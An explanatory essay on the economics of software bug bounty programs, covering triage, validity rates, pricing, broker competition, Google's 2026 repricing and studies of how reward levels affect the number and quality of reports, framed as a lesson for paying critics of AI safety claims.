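# The economics of bug bounty programs, and what they teach about paying critics of AI safety claims

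## What is a bug bounty program, and what can be measured about one?

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organisation (the vendor) to pay outsiders (hunters) who report security flaws in its systems under published rules. Large technology companies and some governments run such programs. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's records, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now run them too. The same design could be used to pay anyone who disproves an AI developer's claim that its system is safe. Whether this would produce the same results depends on what bounties have achieved for software.

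Nearly all software contains bugs, and most are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone breach the system's security by reading or altering other people's data, running their own code on the machine, or taking the service down. Suppose a shop's website shows a customer an invoice at an address ending in 1041, and changing the number to 1042 brings up somebody else's. The page works correctly for every honest customer, so testers may never find the flaw unless they try to misuse the page.

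A vendor's own engineers look for flaws, but there are only so many of them, and a public offer reaches people the vendor has not hired. Google paid 632 hunters in 68 countries in 2023, according to Wang and colleagues. The vendor also pays only for results, so a hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. Whoever finds a flaw can keep quiet, publish it, use it or sell it, so the vendor offers a reward to hear about it first.

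Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with a bounty. In an unpaid vulnerability disclosure program, the vendor sets out where to send reports and on what terms outsiders may test, and offers thanks instead of money. In a penetration test, the vendor hires testers to attack an agreed list of systems for a fixed period, and pays for their time whatever they find. The vendor also gets a record of how hard the testers looked, which a bounty doesn't provide. Exploit brokers buy flaws and resell them, often to governments or spyware companies, and the vendor may never learn of them. According to Wang and colleagues, brokers offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, but for a much narrower set of flaw types, so a hunter who finds an ordinary website flaw probably can't sell it to a broker.

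Bug bounties are older than the web. In 1983 the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, and in 1995 Netscape opened a program for a test version of its browser. In 2005 the security company TippingPoint started the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' products and passes them to the vendors for repair. Google began its programs in 2010 and awarded over $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. HackerOne opened in 2012 and Bugcrowd at about the same time; both are platforms, companies that host programs for many vendors. In 2016 the US Department of Defense used HackerOne for "Hack the Pentagon", a 24-day program in which hunters found 138 vulnerabilities.

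### The life of a report

GitLab, which sells tools for writing and releasing software, has run a bounty program on HackerOne since 2018 (GitLab, 2026). It also publishes the instructions its security staff use, GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, so readers can follow a report as it passes between staff.

The hunter describes the flaw, what an attacker could do with it, and the steps that reproduce it. HackerOne's analysts do the first triage, which means reading the report, reproducing the flaw, and deciding whether it is valid, new and serious. Reports that pass go to GitLab, where the engineer on rotation usually trusts the analysts' finding but may repeat the test. GitLab tells its engineers to write their own attack code for this, since the hunter's might be malicious.

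Many reports stop at triage without a payment. HackerOne's *Report States* gives the usual labels:

- A **duplicate** describes a flaw the vendor already knows about. Usually only the first hunter to report a flaw collects the bounty.
- An **informative** report is accurate but calls for no action, often because the vendor has decided to live with the risk.
- A **not applicable** report contains no reproducible security problem.
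- **Spam** does not describe a security flaw at all, or is incomprehensible or abusive.

A report can also be out of scope, meaning it concerns a system or type of flaw that the program's rules exclude. The labels affect the hunter's public score. HackerOne adds seven points for a report that leads to a repair, and deducts five for one marked "not applicable" and ten for spam.

The GitLab engineer grades the severity of a valid report with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula based on factors such as the attack's complexity, the access the attacker needs beforehand, and the damage that follows. The engineer proposes a bounty based on the grade and opens a confidential task, with a due date, for the team that owns the faulty code. GitLab normally pays part of the bounty at this point if the flaw is of medium severity or above. Colleagues then vote on the total, which needs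 one approval for a low or medium flaw and two for a high or critical one. GitLab pays the rest when the fix ships, though it may pay after 30 days if the fix is slow. It makes the flaw public 90 days after the patch and may also publish the hunter's report.

Google deals with bug hunters directly, without a platform, and its own engineers triage the reports. Google tells hunters that a panel votes on the reward, usually within two to three weeks. Staff turn accepted reports into "product bugs" for the teams concerned. One report can produce several product bugs, but Wang and colleagues write that most produce none. The number of reports therefore differs from the number of flaws, even within one company.

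### Who runs the program, and who may enter

Google runs its own programs, while GitLab's is hosted on a platform. This affects which reports each party sees. An analyst writing in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* explains that, when a vendor buys the platform's triage service, the triage team removes informative, duplicate and not applicable reports before passing the rest to the vendor's staff. A count of the reports that reach the vendor will therefore include a smaller share of these than a count of all submissions.

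Programs are also either public, open to anyone who accepts the rules, or private, open only to invited hunters. Vendors often move from one to the other. According to a HackerOne marketing case study, *GitLab achieves stronger continuous security and over $1M in bounty payouts*, GitLab started with an unpaid disclosure program, moved to a private bounty and then opened it to everyone, building up its triage capacity along the way. A study that starts at the public launch of such a program misses the private phase, when invited hunters may already have found the easiest flaws.

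### Three quantities

**Validity rate** is the share of submitted reports that the vendor or platform confirms as vulnerabilities. GitLab's *The 2023 bug bounty year in review* (2024) gives 1,277 reports received and 318 valid:

318 ÷ 1,277 = 24.9%

**Cost per valid report** is, in its simplest form, bounties paid divided by valid reports. GitLab paid $843,639 that year:

$843,639 ÷ 318 = $2,653

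This leaves out staff time, platform fees and the repair itself. Staff time is significant because somebody has to read the invalid reports too. At GitLab's 2023 validity rate, each hour that staff spend on the average report means about four hours of staff time per valid report. A low figure also doesn't prove that a company got a good bargain. Wordfence (2026), whose program covers software for the WordPress publishing system, reported an average of $141.56 per validated in-scope submission for January 2026. That is about a nineteenth of GitLab's figure, but the two companies are buying flaws in very different products.

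**Elasticity of supply** is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, the number of distinct vulnerabilities per month rose by 36.57% and the average reward paid per vulnerability by 177%, in the data of Wang and colleagues:

36.57% ÷ 177% ≈ 0.21

If this relationship is causal, a 10% higher reward leads to about 2% more reported flaws. However, the reward used here is the average Google paid, which changes with the mix of flaws even if the price list stays the same. In two Google programs that didn't raise their rewards, the average payment still rose by 76%.

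Of the three, validity rate looks the simplest but is the hardest to compare across programs. GitHub (2015), reviewing the first year of its program, counted 1,920 submissions, of which 869 "warranted further review", and 73 previously unknown vulnerabilities that it fixed. Its validity rate was 45% or 4%, depending on which of these counts as valid. The software company Atlassian received 1,018 submissions in the last quarter of 2025 and judged 267 of them valid, which is 26%, yet it reports an average "valid bug to noise ratio" of about 35.8%. It may have divided valid reports by invalid ones, which gives 35.6%. It may instead have taken an unweighted average across its programs, which would exceed 26% if small programs had higher ratios, and one of them had a ratio of 100%. Either way, the gap between Atlassian's 35.8% and GitLab's 24.9% is mostly due to a difference in definition.

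Platforms also disagree about the labels. The table compares HackerOne's reputation points with the rules in Bugcrowd's help pages and in *Submission states & close reasons*, a guide from the European platform Intigriti.

| Outcome | HackerOne: hunter's reputation | Bugcrowd: valid submission? | Intigriti: hunter's validity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Depends on how the original ended | Takes the original's status | Rises |
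| Informative | No change | Valid | No change |
| Out of scope | Often closed as informative, so no change | Invalid | Falls |
| Not reproducible | −5 | Invalid | Falls |

The rule on inherited status comes from Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*. Bugcrowd classifies informative reports inconsistently, as "rejected" on one help page and as "accepted" in its overview of submissions.

A hypothetical batch of 100 reports contains 25 new flaws, 20 duplicates of those flaws, 15 informative reports and 40 worthless ones. Its validity rate is 25% if only new flaws count, 45% if duplicates also count, and 60% if informative reports do too. The meaning of "duplicate" also varies. HackerOne uses it for anything the vendor already knew, whereas Google uses it only for flaws that a hunter had already reported, and closes reports of flaws its own staff had found as "won't fix". Politeness can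 also affect the data, and Intigriti has to ask its customers not to label bad reports "informative" to soften the rejection.

### What the records leave out

Researchers have used four sorts of data. The easiest to get, platforms' public pages, is the least representative. These pages show open programs and the reports that vendors agree to disclose. Under GitLab's instructions, for example, staff cancel requests to publish reports closed as informative or not applicable, unless the hunter insists, and they typically do not publish problems that needed no change to GitLab's code, such as a leaked password. Public pages are reasonable evidence of what a successful report looks like, but they can't show how common success is, and private programs hardly appear on them.

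A platform's proprietary data can fill gaps in the evidence on private programs and rejected reports. But the platform decides who may see the data, which cover only the vendors that chose to become customers.

Vendors' internal records give the most detail about a single program. Wang and colleagues had Google's data on 957 vulnerabilities from 487 hunters, including the payment for each flaw and the reviewers' grades for severity and quality. This let them study the effect of a change in payments, which earlier observational studies had struggled to do. But they could not see what the same hunters were doing in other companies' programs, and they leave open whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws anyway. All of them list an affiliation with Google, which was probably necessary for access to such records, but it is a reason to want the same analysis from another company.

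Surveys and interviews can provide information that program records don't, such as people's motives, their frustrations and the flaws they chose not to report. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Akgul and colleagues in which hunters ranked rewards among their most important motives. But surveys and interviews only cover people willing to answer, and those who gave up on bounties years ago are hard to find.

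Two gaps run through all of this. Hunters do not clock in, so nobody knows how many hours went into the searches that found nothing, and without hours there is no wage and no measure of effort. The other gap is worse. The number of flaws reported, *R*, is the number that exist, *N*, multiplied by the share that someone finds and reports, *p*:

*R* = *N* × *p*

Programs observe *R*, the number of reports. Ten reports could come from a product with 12 flaws that hunters searched thoroughly, or from one with 1,000 flaws that they barely searched. When reports dwindle, the software may have become safer or the hunters may have gone elsewhere, and a program can't tell which from the count alone. Wang and colleagues list the changing number of flaws in Google's systems among the factors they could not control for.

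Platforms' annual reports need particular care, because the platforms sell the service they are measuring. HackerOne announced in October 2025 that programs on its platform had paid out $81 million in a year, 13% more than the year before. There is no reason to doubt the sum, but payouts rise when more vendors sign up, when vendors raise their rewards, and when products have more flaws, and only some of these are good for security. The marketing case study on GitLab has the same slant. It reports more than $1.2 million in bounties, over 550 resolved reports and a one-hour average response time. These figures all measure activity, and a prospective customer can't learn from them how much staff time went into reports that proved useless.

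Vendors have a milder version of the same interest. In its review of 2025, Google presented its record payout as a sign of the program's value, and GitLab called its 2023 awards "money well spent". Payouts are a cost, though they can show that hunters took part and that the vendor kept its promise to pay them. A platform's figures can show year-to-year trends if its labels and mix of customers stay the same. A claim that bounties save money or prevent attacks needs evidence of what would have happened without them.

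## How much do programs pay, and what sets the price?

Until April 2026 Google advertised up to $1 million for a single attack on its Pixel phones. The largest award it paid in 2025 was $250,000, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). The advertised maximum applies only to the most serious attack a program lists, and years may pass without anyone collecting it. The average reward is a better guide to what an ordinary flaw earns, and the total paid each year mostly reflects the size of the program.

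Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 hunters in 2025, up from $11.8 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2019. It paid about $2.9 million of the 2025 total, or 17%, at the four live events for invited hunters that it describes. One event, on its cloud products, produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, about $12,300 per report.

Other large vendors advertise high maximums. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million in October 2025, for a chain of flaws that could achieve what commercial spyware does, and said bonuses could raise a payment above $5 million. In 2017 Microsoft set a maximum of $250,000 for flaws in Hyper-V, the software that keeps virtual machines apart on a shared server. In 2022 Meta set a maximum of $300,000 for flaws that let an attacker run code through its mobile apps.

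Ordinary rewards are far smaller. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) gives an average bounty of $1,090 for the year to June 2025. It also reports that programs on the platform paid $81 million in total that year and received 84,900 valid reports. That is $954 per report, so the $1,090 average probably excludes valid reports that earned nothing. The following year, programs paid $89.1 million for 92,194 valid reports, or $966 each (HackerOne, 2026).

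The $81 million averaged almost $42,000 per active program, but most programs paid less. The 100 largest paid $51.4 million in total. The other roughly 1,850 paid $29.6 million, an average of $16,000 each, so at most about 700 of them could have paid $42,000 or more.

HackerOne's 2025 report lists median and mean "payouts" for critical flaws by industry. Among internet and online services, the median is $9,000 and the mean is $30,988. Among cryptocurrency companies, the median is $60,000 and the mean is $488,467. The means are much higher because a few very large values raise a mean but hardly move the median, which is the middle value. These figures can't be rewards that anyone received, because the 95th percentile for cryptocurrency is $2 million, while all the cryptocurrency programs on the platform together paid only $953,505 that year. HackerOne's 2026 edition calls the equivalent figures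 "maximum bounties", so they are best read as the top of each program's price list. On that reading, half of the internet companies promise $9,000 or less for their worst flaws, and a few that promise $100,000 or more account for most of the gap between median and mean.

Actual payments are skewed in the same way. In December 2025 Wordfence paid $12,402, an average of $83.23 per submission, which implies about 149 submissions. One of them earned $1,502, or 12% of the month's total. By April 2026 the average had risen to $205.86, so a small program's average can more than double within months.

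### What vendors pay more for

Vendors mostly price a flaw by the damage an attacker could do with it. The public price list that GitHub (2026) introduced in July runs from $250 for a low-severity flaw, through $2,000 and $5,000, to $10,000 for a critical one. The damage depends partly on what surrounds the flaw. A browser keeps risky code in a sandbox, a walled-off process that can't touch the rest of the computer, so a flaw inside the sandbox is worth less to an attacker than one outside it. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reserves the highest reward in the Firefox program for attacks that break out into the browser's main process. Mozilla planned to put Firefox's graphics code in a sandbox on every operating system during 2026 and now grades graphics flaws as sandboxed ones, so the same coding mistake earns less than before.

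HackerOne's totals by type of flaw allow a rough comparison of prices across the platform. The table's averages are total rewards divided by valid reports for the year to June 2025, and the last column compares them with the previous year's averages.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Average per valid report | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Run their own code on the vendor's system | $1,645 | +11% |
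| Insecure direct object reference | Open another customer's record by changing its number, as with the shop's invoices | $1,265 | −5% |
| Business logic error | Abuse a legitimate process, such as refunds | $1,131 | −20% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another visitor's browser | $635 | +8% |
| Misconfiguration | Use a setting that the vendor left unsafe | $445 | −5% |

Difficulty also matters, because a vendor has little reason to buy a flaw that its own tools would have found within days. Google doesn't pay for a Chrome flaw if one of its automated testing tools finds it within 48 hours of the report, and Mozilla gives its tools seven days. But a vendor can't see how long a hunter worked, so it has to guess the difficulty from the type of flaw and its location. A hunter who spends a month on a flaw in a low-paying category still gets the low price.

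A good report saves the vendor work, so quality affects the price as well. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* bases rewards on potential harm and report quality. A hunter who points to a possible flaw without demonstrating it gets a reduced reward or none, and one who supplies a patch that Google uses gets an extra $500 to $2,000. GitHub also bases the price on who is reporting. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), a critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, but now earns $10,000 in the public program and $30,000 or more in a permanent invite-only tier. GitHub is paying partly for a hunter's track record, which helps its staff judge how far to trust the next report.

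### Competition from brokers and criminals

In its 2024 price list, the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner, and up to $3 million for a full attack through Chrome. Google's top price for a full Chrome attack in 2026 was $250,000, a twelfth of Crowdfense's.

Brokers make offers this large for only a few kinds of flaw because their customers usually want secret access to a particular person's phone or computer. These customers need flaws in software that nearly everyone runs, and several at once, for example one to run code inside the browser and another to escape its sandbox. A flaw in one company's website gives access only to what that company holds, and the company can fix it for everyone at once.

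Criminals are interested in a wider range of flaws than governments are, and the criminal alternative to a bounty is hardest to ignore when a flaw gives direct access to money. Cryptocurrency companies may advertise such high maximum bounties because someone who can steal a customer's coins doesn't need to find a buyer for the flaw.

Google doesn't try to match the brokers' prices. In its Chrome FAQ, it concedes that brokers may pay more, but argues that their money buys the hunter's silence and that the flaw may be used against activists and dissidents. Google offers public credit, contact with its engineers and the freedom to publish. These are worth something to a hunter who wants a reputation or a clear conscience, so a vendor can buy some flaws for less than a broker would pay. How much less is unclear, because neither side publishes the deals it lost.

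### Google's repricing in 2026

On 30 April 2026 Google raised its prices for Android and lowered them for Chrome. Three of the Android awards rose by half. The top one is for an attack on the Titan M2, the security chip in Pixel phones, that needs no action by the owner and survives a restart. It rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. The award for the same kind of attack that does not survive a restart rose from $500,000 to $750,000, and the one for extracting data from the phone's secure hardware rose from $250,000 to $375,000.

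Google lowered most standard rewards for Chrome. The base price for a memory-safety flaw, in which the browser reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, became $500, with multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Google also dropped the bonuses it had introduced in 2025 for hunters who showed they could run code in the process that draws web pages, or read and write its memory at will. Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that AI had made such finds "almost routine". The maximum reward for a complete attack on Chrome stayed at $250,000, but the new rules allowed only four such awards.

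Another reason Google gave was that hunters could now produce long write-ups with no effort, while its internal tools could explain a bug and suggest a fix. Google had previously paid for that analysis as part of a report, but now it wanted a short report with proof that the bug exists.

Hunters objected that some Chrome rewards were now a tenth of their previous size, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Chrome's release notes list two payments that fit that description, both for critical "use-after-free" flaws, in which the browser goes on using memory it has already released. Google (2026) paid $25,000 for one that a hunter reported on 27 March, in a graphics component called ANGLE. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists $2,500 for one reported on 8 August in WebGL, another graphics component. The flaws may have differed in how easily an attacker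 could use them, so the two payments are consistent with the complaint but don't prove it.

*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google accepted that a single report might earn less, but expected its total rewards for 2026 to rise. A higher total would count against the charge that Google is cutting costs, but individual hunters could still lose income. A hunter whose reward per flaw falls by 90% has to find ten times as many flaws to earn the same, and a larger total doesn't help if it goes to other people.

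On 13 October Google reversed part of the cut. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) gives the new base as $2,000. A use-after-free flaw can now earn up to $10,000 in the browser, network or graphics process and up to $8,000 in the process that draws pages. Demonstrating a controlled write to memory from a web page can earn up to $20,000. Google also offers up to $20,000 for serious sandbox escapes that don't involve memory errors, and a flat $2,000 for other medium-severity flaws if the report contains or leads to a fix. The new prices apply to reports sent after 30 April that Google has not yet assessed. OKDIARIO reports that by 16 October Google had awarded all four of the full-attack payments, so the best-known reward on the Chrome list was no longer available.

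### Does AI make flaws cheaper?

The argument behind the April cuts is about scarcity. A bounty has to be high enough to make a search worthwhile. If AI tools let many hunters find a routine flaw in minutes, the vendor can offer less and still receive the report, while bounties for flaws that need rare skill hold steady or rise. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Kara Sprague, the company's chief executive, similarly predicts that bounties will fall for routine medium-severity flaws and hold steady or rise for flaws that take deeper investigation.

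Total payouts have nevertheless gone up. Sprague says that hunters' payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. This doesn't refute the argument, because the total is the number of rewarded flaws multiplied by the average reward:

total payouts = flaws rewarded × average reward

If the number of rewarded flaws rose by 60%, for instance, a 26% rise in total payouts would mean that the average reward fell by 21%. Sprague also says that valid reports have grown 1.9 times since January 2025, which would suggest a fall in the average reward if payouts grew more slowly over the same months. But her two figures cover different periods, and HackerOne's yearly totals show that payment per valid report barely changed, from $954 to $966. So there was no general fall in prices by June 2026, though the average could have stayed stable while rewards fell for routine flaws and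 rose for rare ones.

Average payments by type of flaw for the year to June 2025 run counter to the claim that vendors already pay a premium for what AI can't find. Hunters surveyed by HackerOne named business logic errors most often as the type AI tools are worst at finding, yet the average payment for them fell by 20%. The average payment for cross-site scripting, which automated tools find well, rose by 8%. These figures don't disprove the claim, because the mix of severities may have shifted within each type and the period ended before the AI tools that Google was reacting to in April 2026, but the claim needs better evidence than this.

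The argument also covers only the cost of finding a flaw. As Sprague notes, cheaper discovery helps attackers too, so medium-severity flaws may become more dangerous to leave unrepaired. That is a reason to pay more for them, but whether a vendor does depends on whether it can repair the flaws it buys. The number of valid reports still open on HackerOne rose 131% from 2024 to 2026, and another medium-severity report is worth little to a team that won't reach it for months. HackerOne cited limited repair capacity when it paused payouts from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, it said that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted.

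Scarcity alone does not easily explain Google's October increase, since AI tools did not get worse between April and October. Google may have cut its prices too far and lost reports it wanted, but it said it wanted to reward more kinds of deep research. OKDIARIO notes that Google has not published its total for 2026 so far or the number of reports it assessed at the April prices.

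## Do higher rewards bring more or better reports?

A vendor that raises its rewards may get more reports, better reports, or the same reports at a higher price. Comparing high-paying programs with low-paying ones can't show which, because pay and reports influence each other. A large company may pay well and also have more code to search, so high pay would go with many reports even if hunters ignored the money. An old program may raise its rewards to keep hunters interested after they have found the easy flaws, and then high pay goes with few reports. The average reward also depends on the mix of flaws reported. If hunters report ten minor flaws in February and two critical ones in March, the average reward rises and the number of reports falls, even though the vendor pays the same for each kind of flaw.

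### HackerOne's programs, 2014 to 2020

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, tried to separate these effects using HackerOne's records, which include private programs. Ng worked in the company's data science department. The data contain more than 3,800 observations, each covering one program for one month between August 2014 and January 2020. The median program received four valid reports a month, and the median bounty was $367.

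The study estimates how the number of valid reports varies with the bounty, controlling for factors including the program's age, the company's revenue and industry, the time it takes to fix a flaw, and the number of new programs opening on HackerOne. The last two complicate the estimate because the number of reports can also affect them. Receiving many reports slows a security team down, and companies may open programs because existing ones are getting plenty of reports.

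Sridhar and Ng handle this with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it, so it isolates changes in the cause that the outcome can't have produced. Their instrument for the number of new programs is the number of data breaches publicly reported in the United States over the previous nine months. News of breaches may persuade a company's board to open a program, but it shouldn't change how many flaws hunters find at a company that already has one. Their instrument for repair time is the same program's repair time three months earlier.

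Neither instrument applies to the bounty itself, so the estimated effect of pay lacks this protection. One version of the analysis compares each program only with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between programs, such as company size. It can't account for changes in the severity of the flaws or in the range of systems hunters may test, because the data don't measure either reliably.

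In the main instrumental-variable estimate, a 10% higher bounty adds about 0.075 valid reports a month. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the bounty is 0.79, and dividing it by the median number of reports gives the elasticity:

0.79 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.20

Comparing each program with itself gives an elasticity of 0.17, and Sridhar and Ng report a range of 0.1 to 0.2 "at the median". A median program that doubled its bounty would get roughly one more valid report every two months. In their equation, doubling the bounty adds the same number of reports at every program, so the implied elasticity at a program with 40 reports a month is 0.02. That lower figure follows from the form of the equation, and hunters at busy programs may respond quite differently.

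A program's age has a much larger effect than pay does. Programs at the 75th percentile of age receive 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. By the same estimates, a program would have to multiply its bounty by about 44 to make up the difference through pay alone. That extrapolation is not a sound basis for a budget, but it shows how weak the estimated effect of pay is.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters are "largely motivated by non-monetary factors", which they present as good news for small companies. But a low elasticity doesn't show this. Hunters may want the money but be unable to find more flaws, or they may doubt that they would actually be paid a higher advertised price. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), hunters ranked money highly, but some called the price list a poor guide to what they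 would earn.

Sridhar and Ng also think their estimate is probably too low, because they can't control for severity. Severe flaws earn higher rewards and often take longer to find, which makes higher rewards look less effective than they are. The estimate also doesn't account for the range of systems open to hunters, so it could be too high if vendors open more systems when they raise rewards.

### Google's price rise of July 2024

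Wang and colleagues had a date on which one vendor changed its rewards, which the HackerOne study lacked. Google had left the rewards in its main program largely unchanged since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for Tier 0, the systems where a flaw has global impact, from $31,337 to $101,010. It more than doubled most rewards for its other main products, but did not change the maximum for its least important systems.

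The study's "treated" program combines this main program with the Google Cloud program that split off from it in October 2024. The "untreated" programs, which kept similar rewards throughout, cover abuse of Google's products and flaws in its open-source software. From January 2023 to December 2024, the treated program received reports of 957 vulnerabilities, and the untreated programs received another 367 from 199 hunters. Wang and colleagues left out flaws from special grants and live events. Excluding them probably makes the measured gain smaller, since Google ran several of these after it raised rewards and they kept some of its best hunters busy.

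The simplest test compares the monthly average in the 18 months before the rise with the average in the six months from July. Google received 12.9 more vulnerabilities a month after the rise (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 22.0), but this comparison can't distinguish the effect of the higher reward from growth that was already under way.

A discontinuity test is meant to deal with that. It fits one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after, then measures the gap between them in July 2024. Slow-moving influences, such as the growth of Google's code, should be almost the same in June and July, so a sudden jump would suggest that the higher reward had an effect. The estimated jump was 13.1 vulnerabilities a month, but its interval, −2.5 to 28.6, includes zero.

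The higher reward could also have worked gradually, since a hunter who starts looking in July may find nothing until the autumn. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the monthly count climbed faster after July. It did, by an estimated 3.7 vulnerabilities per month, but the interval around that estimate also includes zero. A further test found that two lines with a break in July 2024 fit the data better than one, though it can't identify the cause of the break. With only six months of data after the change, the evidence that higher rewards raised the total is suggestive at best.

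The results are stronger for the most valuable flaws. The table gives the elasticities. "High merit" means that Google's reviewers marked a report as exceptional, often because the flaw was both novel and well explained. The groups overlap, so a Tier 0 flaw can also have high merit.

| Vulnerabilities | Extra per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, treated program | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
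| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| All, untreated programs | 1.6 | 0.14 | −0.70 to 1.80 |

An elasticity above one means the number of flaws rose by a larger percentage than the average reward. Tier 0 flaws passed both the jump test and the slope test. The number of high-merit flaws showed no clear jump but rose significantly more steeply, as expected if they take months to find. High-severity flaws passed neither test.

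The reports were better in that more of them covered flaws in important systems and more were of exceptional quality. Tier 0 flaws rose from about 1% of the total to 7%, and high-merit reports from about 4% to 12%. The share of high-severity flaws rose only slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. This pattern fits Google's price changes, which rewarded hunters above all for choosing more important targets.

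### Who found the extra flaws

Hunters who had reported to the program before July 2024 found fewer vulnerabilities in total afterwards. Some hunters leave in any half-year, and the drop was no larger than usual. But these veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit vulnerabilities than before. Wang and colleagues infer that the higher rewards led the veterans to shift their effort to harder and more valuable targets.

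The rest of the gain came from newcomers, although the number of people sending a first report each month didn't rise significantly. Most newcomers never find a genuine bug, but those who arrived after July, unlike earlier ones, included a small group who found unusually many in their first six months. The result therefore doesn't depend on the arrival of one exceptional hunter.

Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing hunters into two types. Some come across a flaw in the course of their work or a hobby, and report it if the reward is worth the effort of writing it up. A higher reward doesn't lead them to find more flaws. Professionals choose where to search, and a higher reward can change that choice. The data are consistent with this account but don't establish it, because they contain nothing about hunters' jobs. The productive newcomers may have been more skilled, may have worked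 longer hours, or may have come over from another company's program, in which case some of the reports Google gained would otherwise have gone to that company.

The study doesn't show whether higher rewards also attract more worthless reports, because its data include only the reports left after Google's engineers had sorted them and merged duplicates. The steady number of newcomers suggests no rush of first-time hunters, but existing hunters may each have sent more bad reports.

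### The price of one more flaw

High-merit flaws rose from 1.50 to 5.67 a month, while the average reward for one rose from $5,064 to $11,567. Google's monthly bill for them therefore went from about $7,600 to $65,600, and the cost of each extra flaw was:

($65,600 − $7,600) ÷ (5.67 − 1.50) ≈ $13,900

This is more than the new average reward because Google also paid the new rate for flaws that people would have reported at the old rate. The added spending on those flaws came to about $9,800 a month, or $2,300 for each extra flaw. The same calculation gives $17,600 for an extra Tier 0 flaw.

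The price rise looks much worse as a way to buy vulnerabilities in general. Google received 37% more of them and paid 177% more for each, so its total bill was about 3.8 times as large. Each extra vulnerability cost 7.6 times the old average reward. Google couldn't buy the high-merit flaws separately, because the same price list also raised rewards for many ordinary ones. The $13,900 figure excludes that expense.

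The figure also depends on the assumption that the higher rewards caused the whole increase. If researchers would have reported half of the extra high-merit flaws anyway, at the old rewards, each of the others cost about $22,800. Either amount may still be a bargain for a company of Google's size, depending on the damage the flaws would have done and whether Google's own engineers would have found them.

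### Weak points in the Google result

The Tier 0 elasticity of 7.24 is based on very few flaws. A rate of 0.33 a month for 18 months is six flaws, and 3.33 a month for six months is 20. If hunters had found three more before July 2024, with the same average rewards, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. The high-merit group is only a little larger, with 27 flaws before the change and 34 after it. The rate probably rose in both groups, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

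Some of the increase in Tier 0 reports could also come from the new labels, if reviewers sorted flaws differently after July. The top column of Google's old price list was for applications that let an attacker take over a Google account, while the top column of the new list was for Tier 0 domains or flaws with global impact. A change in the tier labels alone wouldn't explain the increase in high-merit reports, which reviewers mark separately.

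The Cloud program opened as a separate program in October 2024, with its own publicity, so part of the later increase may be due to that announcement. When Wang and colleagues removed every Cloud flaw, 500 vulnerabilities remained and the increase in the total disappeared, but Tier 0 and high-merit flaws still increased significantly. Removing Cloud makes an increase harder to detect, because Cloud had supplied about 40% of the main program's flaws and a large grant in December drew top hunters away from the rest of the program. Still, the check leaves little support for the claim that higher rewards brought more flaws overall, though the claim about valuable flaws holds up.

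The 76% rise in average pay in the untreated programs, whose price lists stayed the same, is a problem for all of the elasticities. If average pay in the treated program would have drifted up by as much anyway, the price rise added only 57% on top, since 2.77 ÷ 1.76 ≈ 1.57. Allowing also for the 11% growth in flaws in the untreated programs, the overall elasticity becomes:

23% ÷ 57% ≈ 0.4

This is only an illustration, because the two groups might have followed different trends anyway. But it shows that the choice of price measure could halve or double the answer.

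The revised paper also directly compares the program that raised its rewards with those that didn't. The gap in monthly flaws appears to widen after July 2024, but not when Wang and colleagues pretend that one of the other programs raised its rewards instead. They treat this as a visual check rather than a formal test because they have only three programs. More robust versions of the jump and slope tests found no significant change in the total.

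It is also unclear how long the gain lasted. The total kept growing up to September 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit flaws tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may have become harder to find after hunters had found so many in late 2024. If so, the higher rewards partly paid for a backlog of flaws that had existed for some time but hadn't been worth searching for, and a vendor couldn't count on the rate of late 2024 continuing. The comparison with the untreated programs is less useful for 2025, because Google added AI products to one of them and the number of flaws there went up too.

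### When hunters had more time

People decide whether to hunt for bugs partly by comparing the rewards with what they could earn elsewhere, and the Covid-19 pandemic changed that comparison for many at once. In *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022) used Bugcrowd's records to compare March to May 2020 with the same months in 2017 to 2019 and in 2021. They argue that people who had lost their jobs or gone on leave turned to bug hunting.

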